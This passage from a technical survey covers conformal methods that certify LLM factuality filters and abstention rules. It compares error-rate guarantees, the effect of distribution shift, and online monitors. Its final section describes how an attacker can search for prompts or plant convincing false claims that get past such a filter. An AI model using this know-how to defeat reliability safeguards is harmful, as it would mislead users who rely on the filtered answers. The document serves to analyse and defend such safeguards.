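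The other way to make a filter useful is to use a scorer that retains more text at the same target. For example, the learned scorer of Cherian and colleagues raised retention from 24% to 39%. Chen and colleagues compared two kinds of scorer that need no such training. One asks a language model how confident it is in each claim. The other applies an entailment model, a much smaller network trained to judge whether one text supports another, to the reference and the claim.

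On biographies, the entailment model that read the whole reference document matched or beat the language models' confidence ratings, with 184 million parameters against up to tens of billions. Chen and colleagues say it is over 100 times more efficient to run than gpt-oss-20b, but their own estimates of the computation, 4.9×10¹¹ operations against 1.44×10¹³, differ by a factor of about 29. That is still a large saving when the system has to score every claim in every reply.

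Larger language models were not reliably better scorers. Scoring improved with size in the Llama family, showed no trend among the SmolLM2 models and got worse in the Qwen3 family. At α = 0.05, Qwen3-0.6B preserved sufficient answers about as well as Qwen3-32B. How the model was asked for a score mattered more than its size. Numerical ratings worked better than yes-or-no verdicts, presumably because a verdict allows only two score levels for calibration. Averaging five ratings also helped, but asking for step-by-step reasoning or highlighted evidence did not consistently help.

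The conditions favoured the entailment model. The judge labelled biography claims by comparing them with the same Wikipedia page that the scorer had read, so the scorer's task was nearly the same as the judge's and required no knowledge of the person. A small model's lack of knowledge could be a greater disadvantage with a real search engine, which sometimes returns the wrong page. The comparison also used calibration and test data of the same kind, and Chen and colleagues found that the filter can miss its target when the two differ.

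### Three error rates for a system that may abstain

An empty output is effectively an abstention, and many systems abstain explicitly by withholding an answer when the scorer rates it too low. Suppose a system receives 1,000 questions, answers 400 and gets 40 of those wrong. Its error rate is 4% over all questions but 10% among the answers given. A third quantity, the false discovery rate, applies when a system approves some answers from a finished batch. It is the expected share of errors among the approved answers, where the share counts as zero if the system approves none.

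All three lead to sentences like "at most 10% errors". A model that is always wrong shows how differently they work:

| What the guarantee bounds at α = 0.1 | Formula | What an always-wrong model could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Error over all prompts | P(answered and wrong) | Answer 10% of prompts, all wrongly |
| Error among answers given | P(wrong, given answered) | Answer only if calibration goes wrong, with probability at most δ |
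| Expected share of errors in a batch | E[wrong approvals / approvals] | Have answers approved in 10% of batches, all of them wrong |

The batch average also gives a small batch as much weight as a large one. Suppose the system approves 100 answers, 5 of them wrong, on half of all days, and 10 answers, 2 of them wrong, on the other days. The expected share of errors is then 12.5%, although only 6.4% of all approved answers are wrong.

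### Conformal abstention counts errors over all prompts

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) chose the first of these rates in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*. Their scorer relies on self-consistency, the tendency of a model's repeated answers to agree when they are correct and to vary when they are hallucinated. The model answers the same question several times and rates how similar its answers are. The system gives an answer if they are similar enough and abstains otherwise.

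The loss is 1 if the system answers wrongly and 0 if it answers correctly or abstains. A stricter threshold can only turn answers into abstentions, so it never raises the loss, and conformal risk control applies directly. With n = 100 calibration questions and α = 0.1, the developer picks the loosest threshold at which the system answers at most nine of them wrongly.

The theorem bounds the probability that a new prompt receives a wrong answer. An answer counts as correct if its measured similarity to a reference answer is high enough. The probability is an average over calibration sets, new prompts and sampled answers, with the model, scorer, matching rule, α and n held fixed.

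In experiments on question-answering datasets, the method kept the error rate within its bound. On Temporal Sequences, which has long responses, scoring by agreement between answers led to much less abstention than scoring by the probability the model assigned to an answer. This may be because a long correct answer has many possible wordings, each with a low probability. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, the two kinds of score did about equally well.

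The error rate users see is the share of prompts answered wrongly divided by the share answered. This rate is not monotone, because it can rise as the threshold gets stricter. If two of ten answers are wrong, the rate is 20%, and a stricter threshold that withholds five of the correct answers raises it to 40%. Bounding this rate therefore requires other methods, usually hypothesis tests or confidence bounds.

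### Bounding the error among answers given

Dong and Shinnou (2026) use this approach in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*. For each candidate threshold, they count the calibration answers that would pass and the errors among them. They use these counts to compute an upper confidence bound on the true error rate, then choose the loosest threshold whose bound is at most α. If no threshold qualifies, they report that the target is unattainable.

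With probability at least 1−δ over calibration sets, either the method returns no threshold or the theorem's bound holds for the probability that an answer is wrong, given that the system gives it. The probability of a wrong answer is averaged over new prompts and the model's random draws, with the model, scorer, list of thresholds, α, δ and n held fixed. An answer key or a similarity rule determines which answers count as correct. Kotte gives a guarantee of the same form for more general losses.

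Only the answered prompts provide evidence here, so a strict threshold leaves little data for certifying it. To show that the error rate is at most 5% with δ = 0.05, an exact binomial bound needs at least 59 answered calibration prompts with no errors, while Hoeffding's inequality needs 600. This explains why, on TriviaQA with a 5% target, the Hoeffding version yielded no threshold in any of 100 random splits for six of the seven models, while the exact bound yielded one in every split for three of those six.

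The scorer was semantic entropy, which groups ten sampled answers by meaning and measures how scattered they are. At the 5% target, with the exact bound, Qwen2.5-14B answered 62% of TriviaQA questions and got 4.0% of those wrong. At the 10% target, it answered nearly all the questions, since its error rate without abstention was 8.8%.

The procedure that Dong and Shinnou ran is less strict than the one they proved valid. The theorem fixes K thresholds in advance and tests each at level δ/K, while the algorithm tests every calibration score as a threshold at the full level δ. They justify this as fixed-sequence testing, which requires stopping at the first threshold that fails, but their algorithm continues. The theorem therefore does not cover the algorithm, although the measured error rates were mostly below target, so the shortcut may do little harm with large calibration sets.

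Certificates deserve extra suspicion when a procedure rarely produces them. For Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA, the exact version found a threshold for the 5% target in only 14 of 100 splits, and the error rate in those splits averaged 5.5%. A correct procedure could produce this result, because δ limits the share of all calibration sets that yield a bad threshold, including sets that yield no threshold. With δ = 0.1, up to ten of the 14 thresholds could be bad. The same arithmetic applies to empty outputs, with answers in place of calibrations.

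Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, also prefer the error among answers given, on the grounds that everyone can see whether the system has answered. They let the developer choose the share of prompts to answer and then estimate how accurate those answers will be. Split conformal prediction on the uncertainty scores sets the threshold, and Bayes' rule gives

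accuracy among answers = share of correct answers kept × overall accuracy / share of prompts answered.

If the model is right on 60% of prompts, and the system answers half of all prompts while keeping 70% of the correct answers, then 0.7 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 84% of the answers it gives are correct. Xu and colleagues bound the share of correct answers kept (0.7 in this example) from below and the share of prompts answered (0.5) from above. For the model's overall accuracy (0.6), they use its accuracy on the calibration set, so the result is an estimate and not the finite-sample guarantee they describe. With 100 calibration prompts and an accuracy of 60%, the calibration accuracy has a standard error of about five percentage points.

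Xu and colleagues' scorer is the more promising part. It measures how strongly the layers thought to store factual knowledge change the model's internal representation of an answer, and whether the result resembles the pattern in earlier correct answers. With Gemma-3-4B, it ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one between 71% and 86% of the time, depending on the dataset, and beat eight other scores on all six datasets. Accuracy among the answers given averaged 75%. However, the scorer needs many labelled examples. Xu and colleagues used 80% of their data to build it and 10% to calibrate the threshold.

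### Approving answers from a batch

Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, control the false discovery rate. They imagine a hospital that has a model write reports on many X-rays and wants to know which reports it can pass on to doctors without further checks. The method approves or rejects each report but never edits one:

1. Use some of the labelled examples to train a scorer, and keep the other n for calibration.
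2. For each new answer, count the wrong calibration answers that score at least as high. Add 1 and divide by n+1 to get a p-value.
3. Sort the p-values of the m new answers from lowest to highest. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most αk/m.
4. Approve the k answers with the lowest p-values.

A low p-value means that few wrong answers have scored this well. By exchangeability, the probability that a new answer is wrong and has a p-value of at most t is no more than t. Such an answer must be among the top t(n+1) wrong answers in the combined set of n+1 examples, and each example is equally likely to be the new one.

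Suppose n = 199, α = 0.1 and the batch has five answers, with p-values of 0.005, 0.015, 0.055, 0.12 and 0.30. The limits in step 3 are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10. The third p-value is the last one within its limit, so the method approves three answers. Steps 3 and 4 are the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard tool for testing many hypotheses at once.

The theorem bounds the expected share of wrong answers among those approved in a batch. The expectation averages over calibration sets and batches of new prompts, while the model, trained scorer, batch size, α and n stay fixed. An answer counts as correct or wrong according to a rule that compares it with a reference.

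Gui and colleagues tested the method on batches of 500 TriviaQA questions. At α = 0.05, it approved about half of the correct answers from LLaMA-2-13B-chat, a 2023 model, and almost none of those from the weaker OPT-13B. Approving every answer would have given error rates of roughly 25% for LLaMA and 50% for OPT, so the difference was partly due to LLaMA answering more questions correctly.

They also trained scorers on one signal at a time. The false discovery rate stayed under control with every signal, but the share of correct answers approved varied widely. For OPT-13B, word overlap between 20 sampled answers worked best, and the model's own estimate of whether its answer was true was among the worst. Using that estimate as a probability without calibration let through more errors than the target allowed and still approved fewer correct answers than the conformal method.

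Small calibration sets limit what the method can approve, because no p-value can be lower than 1/(n+1), where n is the number of calibration examples. In the smallest experiment, only 30 of the 100 labelled examples remained for calibration, so at α = 0.05 the method could approve either none of the 500 answers or at least 323. With 500 labelled examples, 150 of them for calibration, this minimum falls to 67. Gui and colleagues conclude that a few hundred labelled examples are enough, which fits this calculation for large batches and moderate targets.

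For X-ray reports, they counted a report as correct if a classifier gave it the same labels as the radiologist's report on at least 12 of 14 findings. A report could therefore count as correct and still differ on two findings, one of which might be the reason for the scan. Quach and colleagues had required all 14 to match.

### The abstention floor

However good the scorer, a model that errs too often has to leave some prompts unanswered. Kotte derives the minimum from the model's base risk μ, its average loss when it answers everything. Suppose that μ is above α, that no loss exceeds 1, and that the system answers a share p of prompts:

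1. The answered prompts contribute at most αp to μ, because their average loss may not exceed α.
2. The unanswered prompts contribute at most 1−p, because no loss exceeds 1.
3. Hence μ ≤ αp + (1−p), and rearranging gives

share unanswered = 1−p ≥ (μ−α)/(1−α).

For μ = 0.24 and α = 0.10, the floor is 0.14/0.90, or 15.6%. With 1,000 prompts and 240 wrong answers, a perfect scorer would withhold 156 of the wrong ones, which leaves 84 errors among 844 answers, or 10%.

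Counting errors over all prompts lowers the floor to μ−α, here 14%. Withholding 140 wrong answers leaves 100 errors, which is 10% of the 1,000 prompts but 11.6% of the 860 answers that users receive. The gap between the two guarantees is small with a perfect scorer and enormous with a random one:

| Guarantee, with μ = 0.24 and α = 0.10 | Unanswered with a perfect scorer | Unanswered with a random scorer | Errors among answers with a random scorer |
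|---|---|---|---|
| Error over all prompts | 14% | 58% | 24% |
| Error among answers given | 15.6% | 100% | no answers |

A random scorer cannot make the remaining answers more reliable. It can meet the first guarantee by answering so rarely that the total number of errors is small, though each answer is as likely to be wrong as before. It can meet the second guarantee only by never answering.

The floor is also harder to reach when answers are partly wrong. Kotte's figure of 0.24 comes from Qwen2.5-72B extracting names from news text, where the loss measures how far the extracted names are from the right ones. If every answer had a loss of 0.24, the system would have to withhold all of them, because no subset would have an average of 0.10. Kotte therefore splits the abstention above the floor into two parts, one due to how the losses are spread and the other to how badly the scorer ranks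 the answers.

The results of Dong and Shinnou give an idea of the size of the gap when every answer is simply right or wrong. The table compares the floor with the share of CommonsenseQA questions that their method left unanswered, using the exact bound and a 10% target:

| Model | Base risk | Floor | Unanswered in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 7.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 18.2% | 9.1% | 16.1% |
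| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 12.4% | 23.4% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 27.1% | 19.0% | 39.2% |
| Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 27.4% | 86.8% |

Four of the models abstained about twice as often as the floor requires, and Vicuna-13B about three times as often. The safety margin in the confidence bound explains some of the excess, but for the first four models most of it must come from the scorer, since their measured error rates were within a percentage point of the target. Vicuna-13B's error rate was 7.1%, so the margin added more abstentions for it than for the others.

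### Which configurations passed

Kotte's 716 combinations used six open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and targets from 5% to 20%. Few of them received a certificate under any bound, and the successes were concentrated where the losses varied little:

| Bound | Certified, of 716 | Low variance, of 88 | High variance, of 628 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 51 (7.1%) | 47 | 4 |
| Empirical Bernstein, which uses the variance | 72 (10.1%) | 65 | 7 |
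| Sequential betting | 80 (11.2%) | 72 | 8 |

The low-variance group probably consisted largely of one easy task, extracting data into a fixed format, where the average loss was only 3%. On the other seven datasets, the average base risk ranged from 33% to 80%. Natural Questions had the 80% risk, so even the best possible system would have to abstain on at least 78% of its questions to meet a 10% target.

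In the main run, none of the certified combinations exceeded its target on the test data. Over five random splits, one of the betting method's 409 certificates exceeded its target, far fewer than δ = 0.1 allows. The bounds are therefore cautious. A tighter bound could certify somewhat more, but it could not get below the floor.

More tolerant targets helped modestly. At a 40% target, the best bound certified 28% of the combinations for finding names, 13% for question answering and 19% for multiple choice. The order of the bounds also changed. At 30%, Hoeffding certified 42 of 179 combinations, betting 41 and Bernstein 35. Bernstein certified fewer because its formula includes a fixed penalty that outweighs its advantage when the losses vary a lot.

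Kotte also compared the scores and found that agreement between repeated answers ranked outputs best on seven of the eight datasets. It placed a better output above a worse one about 82% of the time on TriviaQA, but only 60% of the time on multiple-choice science questions. Semantic entropy did barely better than chance on most datasets, probably because Kotte's version treated answers as different in meaning whenever their wording differed. Combining several scores raised the ranking accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points on average and never certified a case that no single score could.

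A better model lowers the floor. Average base risk fell from 49% for Qwen2.5-3B to 36% for Qwen2.5-14B. The best current models would do better on these tasks, so the certification counts do not apply to them, but the formula does. A developer can measure μ on labelled prompts before calibrating anything and use the formula to work out how often the model would have to abstain to meet a target.

### Steering generation instead of deleting claims

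A filter works with an answer the model has already written. The posterior sampling method of Emmenegger and colleagues instead tries to draw a better answer, by sampling only from answers whose combined claim ratings reach a calibrated threshold. As with a filter, the guarantee holds even if the ratings are inaccurate.

In the experiments, the system drew 20 answers per prompt and gave abstention a weight β of 0.1, so each answer had a weight of 0.9/20 = 0.045. If eight answers pass the threshold and one contains an error, the total weight is 8 × 0.045 + 0.1 = 0.46, so the system abstains with probability 22% and gives the faulty answer with probability 10%. If a stricter threshold leaves three answers, including the faulty one, these probabilities rise to 43% and 19%.

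The stricter threshold has made an error more likely, so the loss is not monotone. Emmenegger and colleagues fix this with the worst-case replacement that Angelopoulos and colleagues had described for conformal risk control. In the experiments, this replacement made the method only slightly more cautious than necessary.

They compared posterior sampling with their own version of Mohri and Hashimoto's filter on 682 biographies and 500 competition mathematics problems. Llama-3.3-70B wrote the answers, GPT-4o rated the claims, and GPT-5.4 supplied the labels and judged how useful the outputs were.

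The benefit was clearest in mathematics, where deleting one step can ruin a solution. For targets of 60% and above, the filter produced incomplete solutions at very high rates. Posterior sampling produced fewer, even with abstentions counted as incomplete. When it answered, the share of complete solutions rose as the target became stricter, because the remaining candidates were whole solutions with high scores.

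On biographies, the result depended on how one counts abstentions. Among the answers given, posterior sampling kept more claims than the filter and lost less completeness and helpfulness as the target rose. With abstentions included, its average rating was lower than the filter's. The filter spreads its deletions over all the biographies, while posterior sampling leaves the easy ones at full length and abstains on the hard ones.

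This method's guarantee also counts abstentions as correct, and they affected these results too. Both methods met the same target over all prompts, but the biographies this method gave were slightly less likely to be error-free than the filter's non-empty outputs. The model had too little information about some people to write any accurate biography, and reweighting its answers cannot add that information.

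The method also needs more work per prompt. Calibrating on 632 people with 20 answers each means labelling 12,640 biographies, which is feasible only with an automatic judge. The usefulness ratings also came from a model, GPT-5.4, which rated a heavily cut biography above a statement that the system did not know the person. Emmenegger and colleagues caution that users may disagree.

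## When deployment prompts differ from the calibration prompts

Suppose a hospital calibrates its factuality filter in spring, when a tenth of patients' questions concern drug interactions. In autumn a newspaper reports a dangerous interaction, and such questions rise to half of the total. If the filter lets a false claim through in 40% of replies about interactions and 5% of other replies, its overall error rate rises from 8.5% to 22.5%, even though the model and the threshold are unchanged. Mohri and Hashimoto warn that their guarantee may be lost if the distribution of inputs changes drastically.

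### How exchangeability fails in use

The rank argument holds only if the new example goes through the same procedure as the calibration examples and is equally likely to have any of the n+1 ranks. Either condition can fail in ordinary use.

| Change | Example | Where the proof fails |
|---|---|---|
| New topics | Patients ask about a newly approved drug | The new score comes from a different distribution, so some ranks are likelier than others |
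| Multi-turn conversations | A follow-up question depends on the first reply | The follow-up depends on what the filter deleted, hence on the calibration set, so reordering the examples changes their joint distribution |
| Users who choose prompts after seeing outputs | A user rewords a question until the filter leaves a long reply | The rank is uniform for the first wording, but not for the one the user picked because of its result |
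| Model updates | The provider replaces the model and the developer keeps the threshold | The calibration scores describe the old model's responses, so the new score is not comparable with them |
| Changed retrieval sources | The system searches a different database | The same prompt now leads to different documents and responses, so its score has a different distribution |

Treating each conversation as one example only partly solves the multi-turn problem. Conversations with different users may well be exchangeable, but a user's follow-up depends on what the filter removed, so conversations collected under one threshold don't show how conversations would go under another.

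A theorem by Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues limits the damage when exchangeability fails. Ulmer, Zerva and Martins (2024), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors*, apply it to text generation, where each new token depends on the ones before it. The developer gives each calibration example a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and the coverage is at least

1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢεᵢ, where w̃ᵢ = wᵢ/(1 + Σwⱼ).

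Here εᵢ is the total variation distance between the distributions of calibration example i and the new example, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. If every weight is 1 and every distance is 0.05, a 90% target becomes a guarantee of about 85%. The distances are hard to estimate, so developers can rarely get a usable number from the formula.

When predicting a token, Ulmer and colleagues give more weight to calibration tokens at which the model's internal state was similar to its current one. They calibrated a small OPT model on Wikipedia and tested it on other web text. Their sets contained the next token about 94% of the time and included 15% to 19% of the vocabulary. The earlier method of Ravfogel and colleagues reached 99% coverage, but its sets included 90% of the vocabulary. However, the theorem behind the coverage guarantee requires weights that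 do not depend on the data, and Ulmer and colleagues acknowledge that theirs do.

### Reweighting for a known change

A developer who knows how the mix of prompts has changed can restore the full guarantee by weighting the prompts. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives each prompt x a weight w(x), the ratio of its frequency in deployment to its frequency in calibration. The total weight is the sum over the n calibration prompts and the new prompt. The threshold is the lowest calibration score for which the calibration prompts scoring at or below it hold at least a share 1−α of that total. If no calibration score meets this condition, the threshold is infinite.

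In the earlier factuality filter example, with nine invented responses and α = 0.2, suppose that responses E, H and I answer questions about drug interactions. Suppose also that such questions make up a third of calibration prompts and two thirds of deployment prompts. Each interaction question then has a weight of (2/3)/(1/3) = 2, and each other question has a weight of (1/3)/(2/3) = 0.5. The nine calibration weights add up to 9.

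| New prompt | Total weight | Weight needed (80%) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any question, before the change | 10 | 8 | 0.78 |
| Interaction question, after the change | 11 | 8.8 | 0.96 |
| Other question, after the change | 9.5 | 7.6 | 0.78 |

The eight responses with thresholds up to 0.78 have a combined weight of 8.5, which is enough for the last row but not for the row above it. The patient's six-claim reply kept four claims at a threshold of 0.78 but loses all six at 0.96.

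To prove the weighted guarantee, suppose you see the n+1 examples without knowing which is new. Under exchangeability, each is equally likely to be the new one. When the prompt distribution changes, each example's chance of being the new one is instead proportional to w(x), because prompts that have become more common are more likely to have come from deployment. The weighted threshold therefore lies at or above the new score with probability at least 1−α.

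This theorem bounds the probability that the set misses the right answer, as judged by whoever supplies the labels. The probability is an average over calibration sets drawn from the old distribution and prompts drawn from the new one, with the model, scorer, weights, α and n held fixed. The new distribution must not contain prompts that were impossible under the old one, because weighting can't make up for examples the calibration set could never include.

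The argument also requires the relationship between prompts and labels to stay the same. If an updated model makes twice as many errors on interaction questions but the mix of questions stays the same, every weight is 1 and the threshold does not change. Correcting for this would require the ratio for prompts and labels together, and computing that ratio requires new labels.

For a factuality filter, the input can include the response as well as the prompt. Weights could then in principle correct for a model that writes differently, as long as the same text would still get the same label. A new medical guideline that makes a previously accepted claim false would violate that condition, so weights could not correct for it.

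Uneven weights also make the calibration set less informative. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ², which gives 81/13.5 = 6 for the nine responses. Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with a coverage target of 90%. When they changed the mix of test cases, ordinary split conformal prediction covered 82.2%. Weighting with the true ratios raised this to 90.8%, but coverage varied more between random splits than it had with the original mix.

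### When the weights have to be estimated

Developers rarely know the true ratio, but they can estimate it from unlabelled prompts by training a classifier to tell new prompts from calibration prompts. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of both and gives a prompt an 80% chance of being new, the estimated weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is infeasible on raw text, which has too many dimensions. Its method first converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that represents the prompt's meaning.

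A single unusual prompt can get a very large weight. With 1,000 calibration prompts of average weight 1 and α = 0.1, a new prompt with a weight above 111 makes up more than a tenth of the total, so the threshold is infinite and the set includes every answer. Lin and colleagues avoid this by replacing the new prompt's weight with the largest weight in the calibration set. They report that coverage on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, was more reliable than with standard conformal prediction, especially under large shifts. But an infinite threshold also shows that the calibration set contains almost nothing like the new prompt, and the replacement can hide this.

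*CoFact* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) updates the weights continuously while the filter is in use. Prompts arrive one at a time, with no feedback on whether the replies were correct. CoFact keeps several estimates of the ratio and restarts each after a different number of rounds (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on). Estimates that restart more often adapt faster but are less steady, so CoFact combines them according to how well each has performed so far. It then uses the combined estimate to reweight the calibration responses and compute a new threshold for each prompt.

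The theorem makes these main assumptions:

- A given prompt and response have the same chance of each label throughout.
- No input becomes more than B times as common as it was in calibration, for some finite B.
- The logarithm of the true ratio is a weighted sum of chosen features.
- After an initial period, the estimated ratios do not collapse towards zero on the calibration distribution.

With probability at least 1−2δ, the share of the first T replies that contain a false claim then differs from α by at most roughly

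max((V/T)^(2/3), 1/√T) + 1/√n,

up to constants and logarithmic factors. V is the total drift, which adds up how much the distribution of inputs changes from each round to the next. The features, α and n stay fixed, and the dataset's labels determine which claims are false.

Hu and colleagues describe the gap as approaching zero as T and n grow, but this requires V to grow more slowly than T. If the mix of topics keeps switching back and forth at a constant rate, V/T stays the same and so does the bound. The theorem also has hidden constants, so it doesn't give the developer a figure for any particular month.

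Hu and colleagues simulated four patterns of change over 2,000 rounds, with a 90% target. The table gives the range of averages across these patterns.

| Method | Medical replies without false claims | Claims kept | Biographies without false claims | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original filter | 81–83% | 91% | 88% | 78% |
| Cherian and colleagues | 94–95% | 36–40% | 72–73% | 91% |
| CoFact | 89–90% | 71–72% | 90% | 75% |

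CoFact came closest to the target on both datasets. Cherian and colleagues' method guarantees coverage only for shifts within its chosen class, and the simulated shifts in the biographies probably fell outside that class.

Hu and colleagues also used real prompts from chatbot users, calibrating on the earlier half and testing on the later half. CoFact fell short of the target for about the first 50 steps and came close to it only after about 150. People whose prompts came early in the test half therefore got less protection than the long-run average.

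### Calibrating on another model's responses

Chen and colleagues tested what happens when a developer reuses old calibration data. They calibrated the filter either on 50 labelled examples written by GPT-4 for Mohri and Hashimoto's study, or on 50 written by the same open model as the test responses. They used biographies, mathematics problems and search queries, and plotted the results for a range of targets.

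With Qwen3-4B and the GPT-4 examples, factuality could fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and it fell most in mathematics. Some entailment-based scorers still met the target, but only by deleting many more true claims. These scorers did worse with Llama-3.2-3B, so their apparent robustness depended on the model.

Besides changing the model, this test gave the open models reference material, whereas GPT-4 had answered from memory. The labeller also changed, from people who accepted subjective claims to gpt-5-nano, which was instructed to reject anything ambiguous. A stricter labeller at test time would lower the measured factuality even if the responses were equally good. Chance also affects the result, since a single calibration set of 50 examples typically misses a 90% target by about four percentage points. The results show that old calibration data can be unsafe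 to reuse, but not how much of the shortfall came from the change of model.

In a second test, Chen and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test responses with convincing falsehoods (distractors). GPT-5-nano wrote the distractors and revised each one until it classified the error as one it could have made. As the share of distractors rose, factuality dropped well below the target. In mathematics, it fell sharply even at 10%.

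A small share of distractors causes so many failures because one false claim makes a whole reply count as a failure. Suppose 90% of filtered replies are free of errors, and each reply then gains one distractor, which the filter misses 30% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of the replies remain free of errors.

Chen and colleagues then added distractors to the calibration set too, while keeping the share in the test responses at 25%:

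| Distractors in calibration | Factuality on test responses |
|---|---|
| 10% | Far below the target |
| 25% | Back up to the target |
| 50% | At or above the target, with very strict filtering |

Matching the share of distractors in the calibration prompts to the share in deployment makes the examples exchangeable again, so the theorem applies. But this greatly increased the number of empty replies, because the scorers could not separate the distractors from true claims. A developer would also need to know the deployment share in advance.

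### Adjusting the threshold after each answer

If the developer learns soon after each answer whether it was right, the threshold can respond to actual errors. Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, does this with a simple update. For a system that answers when the score is at least λ, the rule is

λₜ = λₜ₋₁ + γ(Lₜ − α),

where γ is the step size and Lₜ is the loss of the answer at step t, or zero if the system abstains. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each wrong answer raises the threshold by 0.009, and each correct answer or abstention lowers it by 0.001. The threshold holds steady when one prompt in ten gets a wrong answer.

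Adding up the updates over T prompts gives

average loss − α = (λ_T − λ₀)/(γT).

If scores lie between 0 and 1, the threshold can't rise much above 1, because above 1 the system stops answering and the threshold falls. Keeping the threshold from going below 0 does not weaken this upper limit. The average loss is therefore at most about α + 1/(γT), which is 20% after 1,000 prompts and 11% after 10,000. This bound follows from arithmetic and requires no assumption about where the prompts come from.

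However, the bound applies to the long-run average, not to the next answer. If the topic changes and the threshold should rise from 0.5 to 0.8, the system at these settings has to give at least 34 wrong answers before the threshold reaches 0.8. A month of good answers to other people doesn't help a patient who asks during that time.

The average also counts abstentions as correct, so the error rate among the answers that users receive can be higher.

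Kotte set a stricter target of at most 10% average loss among the answers given, and tested thresholds from one dataset on another. Kotte applied thresholds for extracting names from news to social media and Wikipedia text, and thresholds for trivia questions to Google queries. With up to six models per transfer, there were 16 runs, with a base risk between 40% and 84% on the new data. A fixed threshold missed the target in 14 runs, as did the adaptive rule at each of seven step sizes from 0.001 to 0.1. The table shows five of the runs with γ = 0.01.

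| New data and model | Base risk | Loss among answers, fixed threshold | Loss among answers, adaptive rule | Unanswered, adaptive rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media, Qwen2.5-3B | 53% | 52% | 53% | 1% |
| Social media, Ministral-8B | 44% | 19% | 14% | 75% |
| Social media, Qwen2.5-72B | 40% | 67% | 0% | 100% |
| Wikipedia, Gemma-3-4B | 55% | 0% | 54% | 3% |
| Google queries, Qwen2.5-14B | 75% | 44% | 73% | 8% |

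The runs that met the target did so by answering almost nothing.

We can probably learn little from these results about adaptive conformal inference as designed. Kotte prints the update with its sign reversed, so a wrong answer lowers the threshold and makes the system answer more. The results are consistent with this reversed rule, which pushes the system towards answering everything or nothing. In half of the runs, the system left at most 10% of prompts unanswered, and in two it left all of them unanswered. In the first row of the table, the average loss over all prompts was about 52%. The correct rule would have kept that loss below 30%, even if the test stream contained only 40% of that dataset's 1,287 examples.

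Correcting the sign would probably not have met Kotte's target either. The base risk is so high that the rule has to abstain often, and it controls errors only over all prompts.

Kotte reports better results from an earlier run in which the change was gradual. When the test data came from later in the same datasets, a fixed threshold missed the target in 15 of 25 configurations, while the adaptive rule missed it in only one.

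### A monitor that sees every label

Kotte instead proposes a monitor that receives a label for every output, including those it withholds. For each of many thresholds, the monitor tracks the average loss over all past prompts that scored at least that high, and adds a safety margin to get an upper bound. It answers a new prompt only if the prompt's score reaches a threshold whose upper bound is at most α.

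The monitor's bound is anytime-valid, meaning that with probability at least 1−δ it holds at all times at once, so the developer can check it after each prompt. An ordinary confidence bound is valid only at a sample size chosen in advance. The proof uses the running sum of the differences between each observed loss and its expected value given the past. This sum has no tendency to rise or fall, even if the expected losses change, and an inequality limits how far it gets from zero at any time, with the same probability.

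The monitor met the 10% target in all 16 transfer runs. This alone is weak evidence that it works well, because a system that never answers would also meet the target. The abstention floor, which is the minimum share of prompts any system had to leave unanswered to meet the target, ranged from 33% to 82% across the runs. On easier data, where the target was within reach, the monitor answered 65% to 97% of prompts.

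Labels on withheld outputs let the system test a threshold without exposing anyone to the errors. If it receives labels only for the answers it gives, it must answer questions on a new topic to measure its reliability there, and every mistake counts against the target. Once it stops answering, it also can't measure whether its reliability has recovered.

Kotte goes further and argues that no method that gets labels only for the answers it gives can guarantee the target under arbitrary change, but that the monitor can. The proof uses an adversary who makes the first answer wrong, which immediately puts the error rate among answers at 100%. But the monitor also has to decide before the label is available, so the same adversary makes it miss the target too.

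The monitor's theorem bounds the average expected loss over all prompts above a threshold, whether or not the system answered them. The model, scorer and list of thresholds stay fixed, and whoever labels the outputs determines the losses. Suppose the monitor withholds its first 1,000 outputs, finds that 2% are wrong and starts answering. If the topic then changes and the next nine answers are all wrong, the observed error rate over all 1,009 prompts is only 2.9%, even though every answer users received was wrong. Labeling every output makes learning safer when conditions are fairly stable, but it can't protect the first users after a sudden change.

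They also require a verdict for every prompt. For a service with 10,000 prompts a day, that in practice means using another model as judge, and the change in prompts may affect that judge's accuracy too.

### Prompts chosen to cause a failure

An attacker doesn't draw prompts at random. If a filter fails on one prompt in ten, someone who tries 22 unrelated prompts has a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. Lowering the failure rate to 1% raises the number of tries needed for the same chance to about 230. Once the attacker finds a prompt on which the filter fails nearly every time, they can repeat or publish it, however low the certified average failure rate is.

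A certificate over sampled prompts does little to limit such an attacker, as the results on changing distributions show. If no input becomes more than B times as common and the relationship between inputs and labels stays the same, the error rate with an unchanged threshold is at most B times the old one. For B = 2, a 10% error rate can rise to at most 20%. An attacker who sends only a kind of prompt that made up one in a million calibration prompts raises B to one million, so the bound allows any error rate. Weighted conformal prediction with the true weights would remain valid by setting an infinite threshold and withholding everything.

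Chen and colleagues' distractors are a mild form of attack. Gpt-5-nano generated falsehoods meant to be convincing to gpt-5-nano itself, without searching for claims that the filter's scorer would rate highly. An attacker who can see the scores could probably do more damage with the same number of false claims.

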